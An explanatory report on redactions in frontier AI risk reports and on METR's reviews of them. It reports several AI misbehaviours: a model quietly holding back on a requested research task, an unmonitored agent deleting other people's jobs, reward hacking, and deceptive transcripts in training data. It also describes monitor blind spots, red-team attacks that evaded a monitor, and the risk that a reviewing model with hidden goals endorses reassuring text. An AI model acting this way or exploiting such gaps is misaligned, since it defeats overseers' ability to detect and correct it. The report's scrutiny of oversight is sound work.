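The lowest answer available to employees was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it met the threshold, though few people would call a 40% chance very low. The company-wide report mentions the 50% mark, but not that employees couldn't choose a lower one. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

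METR also thought the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling a higher danger level in or out. It placed the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". It then followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it had no chance to correct a mistaken "unlikely". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR had also found in earlier trials that software developers are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

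The survey question specified "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic left that word out of the report. This small change also made the published result look stronger, because expecting a model to fall short even with unspecified improvements is a bolder position than expecting it to fall short with modest ones. METR expected Anthropic to restore the word in the public version and to correct the count.

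### Evidence that would have helped Anthropic

METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but did not think Anthropic had shown this. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded largely by outside evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic published its conclusion in February, because the model had been out for only a few weeks.

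Some of the evidence that Anthropic left out of what it published would have strengthened its case. It privately gave METR an analysis of how its staff used Opus 4.6, scores on an index of capabilities, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this material provided "meaningful additional evidence" of lower risk but did not remove the need for outside evidence. A list of a model's typical mistakes seems unlikely to be very dangerous to publish.

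Most of METR's objections to this section were about its reasoning. For instance, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could cause the same dangers by greatly accelerating research that people still directed. Anyone could make that objection from the public text, but discovering the error in the survey count required access to the nonpublic evidence.

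The two reviews suggest that marked redactions are an unreliable guide to how open a report is. METR checked five marked redactions and found that they had little influence on its conclusions. In a section with no redactions marked, it found a statement that was wrong because Anthropic had left out one fact. This survey error did not change METR's view of the risk, however, and METR never reported on the redactions about weapons, which could be much more important than the five it checked.

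METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the missing evidence. In March it said it had not reviewed whether it was appropriate to include or exclude each piece of information from the private correspondence. In May it said the same about the nonpublic evidence on automated research, and noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any redactions in that section. The four criteria METR used in March apply only to redactions.

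### What METR thinks companies should share

On 27 June 2025, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, an essay it described as preliminary and below its usual publication standard. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary, METR called for more openness but accepted that companies could share some information only with government bodies, with external researchers or through trusted intermediaries.

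METR acknowledged that disclosure could leak information that helps competitors and could give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks. Sharing sensitive details with a smaller audience partly addresses the competition problem. Anthropic did something similar when it told METR how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

The incentive to avoid discovering risks is harder to deal with. Anthropic chose to survey its staff, and five of them gave answers that complicated its case. If it had been required to publish every answer, it might have asked a vaguer question or skipped the survey. A requirement to publish all findings would work better alongside a requirement to look for risks, such as a fixed list of tests and questions for each new model.

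Restricted sharing also leaves the public dependent on summaries that someone has to check against the underlying evidence. METR did this for the survey and for Anthropic's monitoring of the pace of progress. Apart from the problems with the survey, it found the published summaries generally consistent with what Anthropic had told it privately. Anthropic could have published the full survey results in a sentence or two, and they would have been of little use to a competitor or an attacker.

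## 2026: hazardous findings and missing detail in system cards across the industry

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), only about 50 organisations got access, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure. Most outsiders could not test the model, so they depended on Anthropic's documents more than usual. Anthropic published a system card, a risk report and a technical post on the model's hacking abilities, and withheld material from each. It marked redactions in the risk report, gave only summaries of some results in the system card, and published digital fingerprints of reports it was keeping secret in the technical post.

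### Redactions in the Mythos risk report

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that Mythos Preview acts on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated this risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". As in October 2025, it gave misuse and commercial sensitivity as its general grounds for redaction and gave specific reasons in footnotes. The text up to and including the overall rating has 12 of these footnotes, covering 16 places. Eleven cite intellectual property and one cites public safety. None mentions national security or a government request.

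| Subject | Redaction footnotes | What the public text says nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Training, and comparison with earlier models | 4 | Earlier models' good record still counts for something; filters cover much, but not all, of the training data |
| Written reasoning | 1 | The model can handle much longer maths problems when it writes out its reasoning |
| Test of Anthropic's alignment audit | 1 | The audit missed a model that staff had deliberately trained to misbehave, though monitoring caught it |
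| Monitoring of internal use | 4 | The monitor has known blind spots |
| Security and access | 2 | A second employee must approve access to model weights; the model sometimes gets sensitive internal access |

At least one of the labels looks wrong. Anthropic uses another AI model to read records of how its staff use Mythos Preview and flag suspicious behaviour. It admits that this monitor does not cover all use and that there are simple ways to disable it. In the main text, Anthropic says it left out the details "to avoid leaking these in future search and training data", but the footnote at the end of the same paragraph cites intellectual property. A competitor is unlikely to want to copy a monitor's blind spots. Unless Anthropic also removed something else from that paragraph, the label contradicts the explanation in the main text.

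Anthropic also changed its stated reason for what appears to be the same redaction. In a February report, it cited public safety when it removed detail about the rule that a second employee must approve access to model weights. In an April report, it marked a redaction at the same rule and cited intellectual property. It may have removed different text the second time, but the change makes it hard for readers to rely on either reason.

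Anthropic's explanation about training data is unusual because it is about keeping information from future AI models. Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include their own publications, and a model that learned what the monitor misses could exploit those gaps. This worry has some precedent, since early versions of Opus 4 probably picked up a deceptive persona from transcripts that Anthropic had published. A developer can put a marker in a public document so that it can filter the document out of its training data, as Anthropic does with some tests. But the filter could miss quotations and paraphrases elsewhere, and a model could still find the document through a web search.

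These redactions matter because Anthropic's defences, by its own account, "rely to a significant extent on security by obscurity". Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit the blind spots because it does not know about them and cannot practise against the monitor. Readers get some evidence on this. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitor, which caught almost none of the attacks that used the best human strategy. The monitor caught 14 of 15 attacks written by a model that had received varying amounts of detail about that strategy. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the monitor's most important weaknesses, the model did not name the real ones.

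The public therefore knows how bad the monitor's worst blind spot is without learning how to exploit it. This is far more informative than a statement that the monitor catches most attacks. However, readers still can't judge how easily a model could stumble on the blind spot by itself, which Anthropic's argument depends on.

Anthropic also redacted part of its argument from continuity, as it had in both earlier sabotage reports. It now gives this argument less weight because Mythos Preview is a bigger step up from Opus 4.6 than previous models were from their predecessors. It says the argument still holds for the aspects of development "most relevant for alignment". The redaction comes right after this claim, and the public text doesn't list the aspects. The redaction probably matters less than it did in October, when Anthropic relied more on continuity.

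Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the report and listed the changes at the front. One correction was about a test of the system that monitors training for reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without properly doing the task. The monitoring had caught about 90% of the hacks tested, but Anthropic clarified that it had tested one key component, not the full system. The first version had no redaction mark to show that this detail was missing, so its readers could have overestimated what the test covered.

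As in October, Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team and technical staff could read the redacted text. The company also promised to show it to "some external reviewers" and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. No outside reviewer appears to have published an opinion on these 12 redactions. METR's reviews of the February report do not provide one, as the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it does not apply to Mythos Preview. The METR employee who attacked the monitor presumably learned a good deal about it, but that exercise tested a safeguard and did not assess what the public should see.

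Critics also objected to the timing. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the discussion came late because Anthropic's launch partners had access well before 7 April. Anthropic says in its own report that some external pilot users received earlier versions of the model, which partly supports this claim. The company could answer that a limited preview is not a release, and its system card describes the model as not released. Under that reading, though, a developer could give a dangerous model to dozens of companies for months without having to publish anything about the risks.

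### Software flaws and hash commitments

Withholding a finding is easiest to justify when the finding is a flaw in software that people still use. Researchers who find such a flaw normally follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maintainers, give them time to fix it, and then publish the details. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Anthropic's staff could therefore describe only a few, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. They wrote that Mythos Preview had found and exploited flaws in every major web browser, but gave no technical details.

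This reason for secrecy is temporary, because publishing the details does little harm once most users have installed a fix. Anthropic promised to publish the withheld reports within 135 days of telling the maintainer. It set no deadline for lifting any of its intellectual-property redactions.

Carlini and colleagues conceded that the missing details made some of their claims hard to verify, and they published 15 hashes as a partial remedy. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of letters and numbers, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file or find a second file that produces the same hash.

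For example, suppose a locksmith discovers on 1 March that a popular safe has a fault. She writes, "The Model K opens if you tap it twice on the left side", and runs the sentence through a hash function. She publishes only the resulting string and tells the manufacturer about the fault privately. In June, once the manufacturer has fixed the safes, she publishes the sentence. Anyone can run it through the same function and check that the result matches the string from March. If she had changed "left" to "right", the strings would not match.

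The match proves that the locksmith had this exact sentence by 1 March. Someone still has to tap a safe to find out whether the sentence is true. The match also doesn't show whether the fault is serious, whether she found it herself, or how many of her other ideas about safes turned out to be wrong. Until she publishes the sentence, the string proves almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty".

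Hashing such a short sentence on its own is also risky, because a burglar could hash thousands of guesses, such as "The Model K opens if you tap it once on the lid", until one matched. A full report on a software flaw, with working code, is much harder to guess.

### The disclosure ledger

Readers can learn little from 15 hashes about Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of flaws, since the company could have picked its best 15. Anthropic has since built a much larger public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company releases the details of each finding in stages.

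| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends its report | Also the status, severity ratings and date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the software project and the type of flaw |
| If Anthropic withdraws the entry | The hash and commitment date stay, with a note that the entry is withdrawn |

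The last rule keeps withdrawn entries visible so that readers can count them, which fixes a weakness in ordinary hash commitments. If Anthropic could delete entries that turned out to be mistakes, its record would look more accurate than it was. Anthropic also publishes a single hash of the data behind each dated version of the page, so anyone with an old copy can check whether the figures have changed.

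Anthropic takes the commitment dates from its own records, and notes that they can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. A hash can prove only that a file existed by the time someone outside the company could see the hash, so readers have to trust Anthropic for earlier dates. They also can't look up the 15 hashes from April in the ledger, because the ledger uses a longer version of the hash function, which gives a different string for the same file.

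The ledger also omits some of what the models found, because it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, about five times the number of entries. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had told maintainers about 5,087 and knew of 629 that they had patched. It had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check, and warns that these may include false alarms.

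In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that human experts had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. If this rate held, they said, the remaining reports would include over a thousand more critical flaws. By November, the security firms had rated 1,868 flaws, and overall agreement was almost unchanged, at 88%. But the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings and moved most of the others down to "high". Even with the flaws they moved up, they counted 189 critical flaws, over a third fewer than Claude. Anthropic explains that the firms know more about each project's own rules for severity. These flaws are not a random sample, but they suggest that the April estimate of critical flaws was too high.

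flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complains that Anthropic's 244-page system card for Claude Mythos has no count of previously unknown flaws, no breakdown by severity and no rate of false alarms. It points out that the figure of "thousands" comes from Anthropic's launch posts. In the discussion of Zvi's *Claude Mythos the system card*, however, one reader cited the published hashes as a reason to think that the claims about hacking were not overstated.

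The complaint was fair in April, when the public could not check anything behind the hashes. Publishing them did expose Anthropic to embarrassment if it later failed to produce the reports. The ledger now supplies most of what the blog said was missing, including a list of flaws with identifiers that anyone can look up. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the details of individual flaws, but totals and error rates would not have helped an attacker, and it could have included whatever figures it had at the time in the card.

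### Biological, chemical and nuclear tests

Details of a test on biological weapons can stay dangerous for much longer than details of a software flaw, which can be patched. Anthropic nevertheless published many of its biological results, with figures, in the Mythos Preview system card. In one trial, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 mistakes that would each have ruined the work. People who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided that fewer than 1.8 would be a notable result. It also reported the number of participants, the time limit and how the conditions differed from an earlier trial.

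Anthropic withheld the hazardous contents of the protocols. It gave only the broad family of the virus and did not list the 18 mistakes. These omissions are not marked as redactions, but they hardly affect a reader's ability to judge the result. The group sizes matter more, and Anthropic published them. Only 12 people used Mythos Preview and 10 used Opus 4.6.

The chemical results are much less detailed. Anthropic asked two experts in chemical weapons defence to test how much the model could help someone make a weapon, and reported that their "qualitative findings mirror those of our biology red teamers". The section on chemical risks is one paragraph long and gives no scores. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says that some experts who had also tested Opus 4.6 noticed an improvement in chemistry, but doesn't say how large it was. It could have published the two experts' ratings on the scales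 it used for biology, which run from 0 to 4 for help and from 0 to 3 for feasibility, without revealing how to make a nerve agent.

Anthropic was more open about tests it had dropped. It wrote that it had left out the chemical and biological tests on which Opus 4.5 had already reached the maximum score. It also left out a set of creative biology questions that expert testing had replaced, and a set of computational biology tasks because it had found problems with their instructions and scoring. It said these tests had played only a very limited part in its earlier assessments.

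The Mythos Preview card's summary of findings under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers autonomy and chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear weapons. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic said that a US government agency held the nuclear results. The Mythos Preview summary has no similar note, so a reader can't tell whether the agency tested the model and kept the results or didn't test it.

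A common standard would make such gaps easier to see, because readers could spot a missing item even when the developer had not marked the omission. Reports on chemical and biological tests often contained too little for a third party to vouch for the quality of the tests. In response, McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed 28 reporting criteria in six categories, with examples of excellent reporting. The criteria were meant to give developers a checklist and outsiders a way to grade the resulting reports.

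The first version of the standard covers benchmark tests, which score a model on a set of questions or tasks, so it may not apply to Anthropic's work with the two chemistry experts, the part of the card with the least detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard and notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Those bodies can check hazardous results that the public should not see. But wider publication would let more experts find problems with the tests, and revealing a scoring error is seldom dangerous.

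### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI faced a similar problem in September 2026, but it released its model widely. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote that it had therefore "significantly strengthened" its protections against harmful cyber actions.

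Such general wording is normal in a summary, but the decision to release the model depended on those protections. To assess them, a reader would need to know which protections changed, how many staged attacks succeeded before and after the changes, and who carried out the attacks. OpenAI could publish those figures without describing any successful attack, just as Anthropic reported that its monitor failed against the best human strategy.

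OpenAI keeps a dated record of changes to the full card. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note that it had updated some of its alignment tests, along with an appendix of GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on the model. Readers can use these entries to see what OpenAI added after launch, which they can't learn from a general warning of possible updates, such as Google's. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how much a later version can add.

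A more serious complaint about OpenAI is that it reportedly released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 without a system card. The report comes from gentic.news' *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro Released Without Safety Evaluations, Raising Alarm* (2026), a machine-written summary of a post on the forum LessWrong. According to the post, the model was probably the best in the world for many dangerous tasks, including biological research and cyberattacks.

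OpenAI had defended a similar choice in its card for GPT-5. GPT-5's "pro" setting used the same underlying model with more computation, so OpenAI treated the standard model's results as "strong proxies" and did not repeat the safety tests. It made an exception for biology, because the standard model was already close to a danger threshold and extra computation might have pushed it over. The same reasoning could apply to GPT-5.4 Pro, but the exception shows that OpenAI knew the two settings could differ in a dangerous capability. Users of the stronger version would want to know whether OpenAI had checked for such a difference again.

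There is less public evidence on Meta and xAI, and it is older, coming from the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison. The table pairs examples of developers' general wording with what a more specific version could include.

| Developer and document | What the developer published | What a specific version could add |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview system card, 2026 | Chemistry experts' findings "mirror" those for biology | Each expert's ratings, and the general kinds of step where the model failed |
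| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra safety overview, 2026 | Protections are "significantly strengthened" | Which protections changed, and how many staged attacks got through before and after |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, 2025 | Training data is "a large-scale, diverse collection of data" | The main sources, the languages and a rounded size |
| Meta, Llama 4 model card, 2025 | It had evaluated whether the model could automate cyberattacks | The number of tasks, the success rate and the score that would have caused concern |
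| xAI, Grok 3, 2025 | No card found | The basic results of any safety tests |

None of the wording in the table is marked as redacted or comes with a reason. A company that writes in general terms from the start has nothing to mark. Counting marks would therefore rank these documents as more open than the Mythos risk report, which has 16 marks, even though Anthropic disclosed in that report that its monitor could miss nearly every attack of one kind, that its audit had failed to spot a model trained to misbehave, and that it had found errors in its own training and security processes.

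## August 2026: an incident redacted in full, and the reviews that followed

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second company-wide risk report, which runs to 186 pages (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026) and covers the period up to 15 July. It was the first such report since Anthropic committed to disclosing every redaction, and Anthropic included a short section on the scope of redactions among the recent changes to its policy.

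Anthropic disclosed several serious failures in this report but removed its entire account of one incident involving model alignment (whether a model's aims match what its developer intended). The public knows the incident was important mainly because Anthropic also published a review of the report, written by one of its own models, that included an objection to the removal.

### Eleven months without filters

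The most serious disclosure concerned biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers to guard against such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with a model, had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

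The cause was a software flag, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic's reviewers never received the flagged traffic. To find out what had happened, the company went back to the raw transcripts and ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the last 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

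Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. The evidence for this is fairly good, though it depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic was more worried that the gap implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

The gap was still open when Anthropic published its first company-wide report in February. In that report, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It now says the rating should have been low. It also reported in February that, apart from two notable cases, only a few hundred users had access without the classifiers. That count apparently left out the 50,000 contractors, because Anthropic "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Restoring the text behind all ten marked redactions in the February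 section on these weapons would not have revealed the gap.

The table lists other failures that Anthropic disclosed in August, as described by The Next Web and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi.

| Failure | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| Misused access key | A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview without its biological filters. |
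| Written reasoning exposed in training | Models' reasoning affected their training rewards in 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and smaller shares for three other models. |
| Training on bad behaviour | A bug taught an early stage of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to misbehave as well as to report misbehaviour. Anthropic restarted training from before the error. |
| Unmonitored agents | An employee whose use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff noticed after it deleted other people's jobs. |
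| Quiet refusals | Claude held back on a request to invent new ways of making models misaligned. Staff discovered this three days later. |
| Deceptive transcripts in training data | Models trained again on published transcripts of an AI pretending to be aligned, because filters meant to remove them had not worked for several generations. |

Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview's written reasoning is lower than the roughly 8% that Redwood Research reported, possibly because it includes only the episodes the company went on to train with. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had previously believed it had removed almost every source of the problem, and then found more.

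Anthropic had redacted details of its training-data filters in three reports since October 2025. If those passages described the filters in the last row, part of the system was misconfigured while Anthropic was describing it. METR's reviewers could have read all the redacted text in the first of these reports without learning this, because nobody at Anthropic had noticed the problem. Anthropic found it after 15 July, so the company could have waited until the next report to disclose it, but included it in this one.

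### The removed incident

Before publishing, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and its codebase. It asked the model whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The model finished in 24 minutes. It called the section candid and largely faithful, and then made three criticisms:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
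- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, which Anthropic relied on, had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into training data.
- Anthropic had redacted in full an incident that was among the most informative about model alignment.

On the third point, Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Readers therefore know that an incident occurred and that a reviewer with access to the details thought it important. Because the whole account was redacted, they cannot tell which model was involved, what it did, whether anyone was harmed or how Anthropic responded.

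In discussing the redaction, thezvi points readers to section 2.23.1.2, which covers tests of the monitoring that Anthropic runs on internal use of its models. That location is a weak clue that the incident may involve a monitor catching or missing a model's behaviour. Nothing published connects the incident with the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July.

An abstracted version could have been very short, as in this invented example: "In spring 2026, a model used internally repeatedly took an action that its instructions forbade. Our monitoring missed this for several days. We have since changed how we train and monitor for it." Unlike a bare redaction mark, this replacement text would tell readers the general kind of behaviour, how well the safeguard worked and whether the company had reacted, without revealing how to repeat the incident or avoid the monitor.

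Even this could sometimes reveal too much. If the incident exposed a weakness that Anthropic had not yet fixed, mentioning the forbidden action might be enough for someone, or a future model, to find it. An outside company might also have been involved and have a right to confidentiality. But Anthropic has described similar matters in general terms. In April it disclosed how badly its monitor could fail without explaining how to exploit the weakness. In the August appendix on monitoring, it disclosed that a second stage of filtering, which cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, had also discarded most of the real problems in two cases. It is hard to see why Anthropic could summarise these weaknesses but not this incident, although someone who had read the account might know a good reason.

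Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. The Next Web reports no similar statement about the third. Anthropic published the report with the incident still removed.

### How much weight Claude's review can carry

Claude's review had an advantage over METR's reviews in October 2025 and spring 2026. Mythos 5 could search employees' messages, internal documents and code for facts missing from the draft, so it could find unmarked omissions. The model also reported that the decision to raise the risk rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. Comparing the redacted and unredacted reports would not have revealed that disagreement.

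The model's praise for the section is much less useful. Anthropic was trying to show there that models such as Mythos 5 are unlikely to be hiding dangerous goals. If Mythos 5 did have such goals, it would have a reason to call a reassuring report faithful. A reader can therefore trust its endorsement only after accepting much of the conclusion it is meant to support. Mythos 5 began its review by admitting this conflict ("I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models"), which is helpful but doesn't remove the conflict.

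There are also more ordinary reasons to be cautious about the review. Anthropic trained the reviewer and says some of that training went wrong. Mythos 5 is one of the models whose written reasoning leaked into the training signal, and Anthropic suspects that all its recent production models were exposed to some of the deceptive transcripts. A language model asked to review a document may also produce a few moderate criticisms regardless of the document's quality. The reviewer could read a great deal in 24 minutes, but it could find only what employees had written down in places it was allowed to search.

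The complaint about the redacted incident deserves more weight because an Anthropic employee or an outside reviewer with the full text could check it by reading the removed account and judging whether a summary was possible. Anthropic also had no obvious motive to invent a complaint about its own redactions, and it accepted that the criticism was fair.

However, Anthropic controlled the conditions of the review. A less honest developer could bias such a review by limiting the model to harmless channels, asking a narrow question, or running the review ten times and publishing only the mildest result. To rely on such reviews, readers would need the exact instructions, the number of attempts, and a list of the sources the model could search, ideally all confirmed by someone outside the company.

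### METR's review of the misalignment section

METR examined the section containing the incident in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators.

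The internal version presumably contained the account of the incident, so METR's reviewers could consider it when assessing the section. But unlike Mythos 5, they had no messages or logs from the time to compare it with. If Anthropic's staff had described the incident too mildly in the internal report, the model had some chance of detecting this, while METR would have had to rely on the description.

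Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions before publication. Readers can therefore see METR's full opinion of the section, but they can't tell whether the incident would change their own opinion, because that depends on text Anthropic removed from its own report.

### METR's review of the automated-research section

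On 5 November, METR published two documents based on much better access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses what Anthropic wrote in August about AI taking over or speeding up research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is METR's own investigation of how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

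The table compares this access with METR's two reviews in spring 2026 and its October review.

| Review | Text that METR read | Other nonpublic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, sabotage | The full report, including five passages redacted from the public version | A draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026, automated research | The section in the February report, which had no marked redactions | Details of the staff survey, other evidence on the model's abilities, and the material from March |
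| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the August report | None |
| November 2026, automated research | A private version of the August report | Benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, and interviews with researchers |

In the spring, METR mostly asked Anthropic to explain or support claims Anthropic had already made. By November, METR could investigate the underlying question itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had access from 12 August to 29 October and that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

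METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, a rough doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had said they had not. Anthropic treats the threshold as a warning of a far more extreme stage, in which AI improves AI so quickly that a year's progress is equivalent to multiplying its resources by at least a thousand. So a company could cross the threshold while the immediate risk of catastrophe was still low.

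### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private wording was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

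The public statement was not false, since it matched Anthropic's best guess, and Anthropic told readers that it was "less confident" in this assessment, as SiliconANGLE reported. But a reader could have believed that the true figure was 1.3 or 1.5, well below the threshold. A gap of 0.03 is too small to matter when the measurements are this uncertain. For comparison, METR's main analysis of benchmark scores up to October gave an acceleration of about 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

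The figure also affects who checks Anthropic's redactions, because crossing the threshold is one of the two conditions for a compulsory external review. Anthropic therefore had a stake in staying below two, and the public version left out Anthropic's view that the speed-up might already have reached it. A security reason for this omission is difficult to find, since disclosing that view would not have told competitors how to achieve the speed-up.

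Anthropic could reasonably have believed in July that it had not crossed the threshold, which counts only acceleration due in large part to automation. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October, but stressed that this was a subjective judgement. Anthropic could have said it had not crossed the threshold and still disclosed how close its estimate was.

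### Evidence the public could not see

Most of METR's team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They based this on the benchmark scores and other evidence, much of which they could not publish. METR said it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

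These redactions were plainly material, whereas METR had named only two material ones in all its earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports. This time METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

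METR's greater access was partly responsible for this. A reviewer that reads only a report can usually explain its objections by citing public text, but one that sees training measurements and scores for secret models will base its opinion on data the developer has stronger reasons to keep private. The public gets a better-informed verdict that it is less able to check. This is probably still a good exchange, since METR's finding about the threshold contradicted Anthropic's public position and nobody outside the company could have reached it as confidently without such access.

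Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder in charge of the company's scaling policy, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the information had commercial value and could show rivals how to speed up their own work. His defense combines a commercial motive with a safety one, much as OpenAI's did when it withheld details of GPT-4. Helping rivals speed up would be bad for Anthropic's business, and it could also be bad for safety if the whole field then moved faster than people could manage. The safety reason is more persuasive for redacting a training technique than for redacting a measurement of how much faster the company has become. Without a reason for each redaction, readers can't tell how much of the hidden evidence was of each kind.

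METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Outside experts can be especially useful with evidence like this because they might think of an interpretation that neither METR nor Anthropic had considered.

### Candour and the fear of silent omission

thezvi, whose praise for the report presumed that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst, had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in it and had not expected the company to admit to all of them. But he noted that the fully redacted incident might be worse than anything disclosed, and that Anthropic called its published failures only a "representative sample". If they were most of the serious ones, he thought the report was good news. If they were a small part of a much larger set, it was bad news.

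Several disclosures are hard to explain if Anthropic was mainly protecting its reputation. It revealed that it had left biological filters off for eleven months, and lowered its opinion of its own February report as a result. It included the error with the deceptive transcripts even though it discovered the error after the reporting period. It revealed the existence of Model 2, a more capable successor to Mythos 5 that it used heavily inside the company and did not plan to release. Outsiders might otherwise never have known the model existed. It also published Claude's review, including the complaint about the incident, when it could have left the review out. The company says it discloses failures partly so that other developers will check for the same ones, and The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

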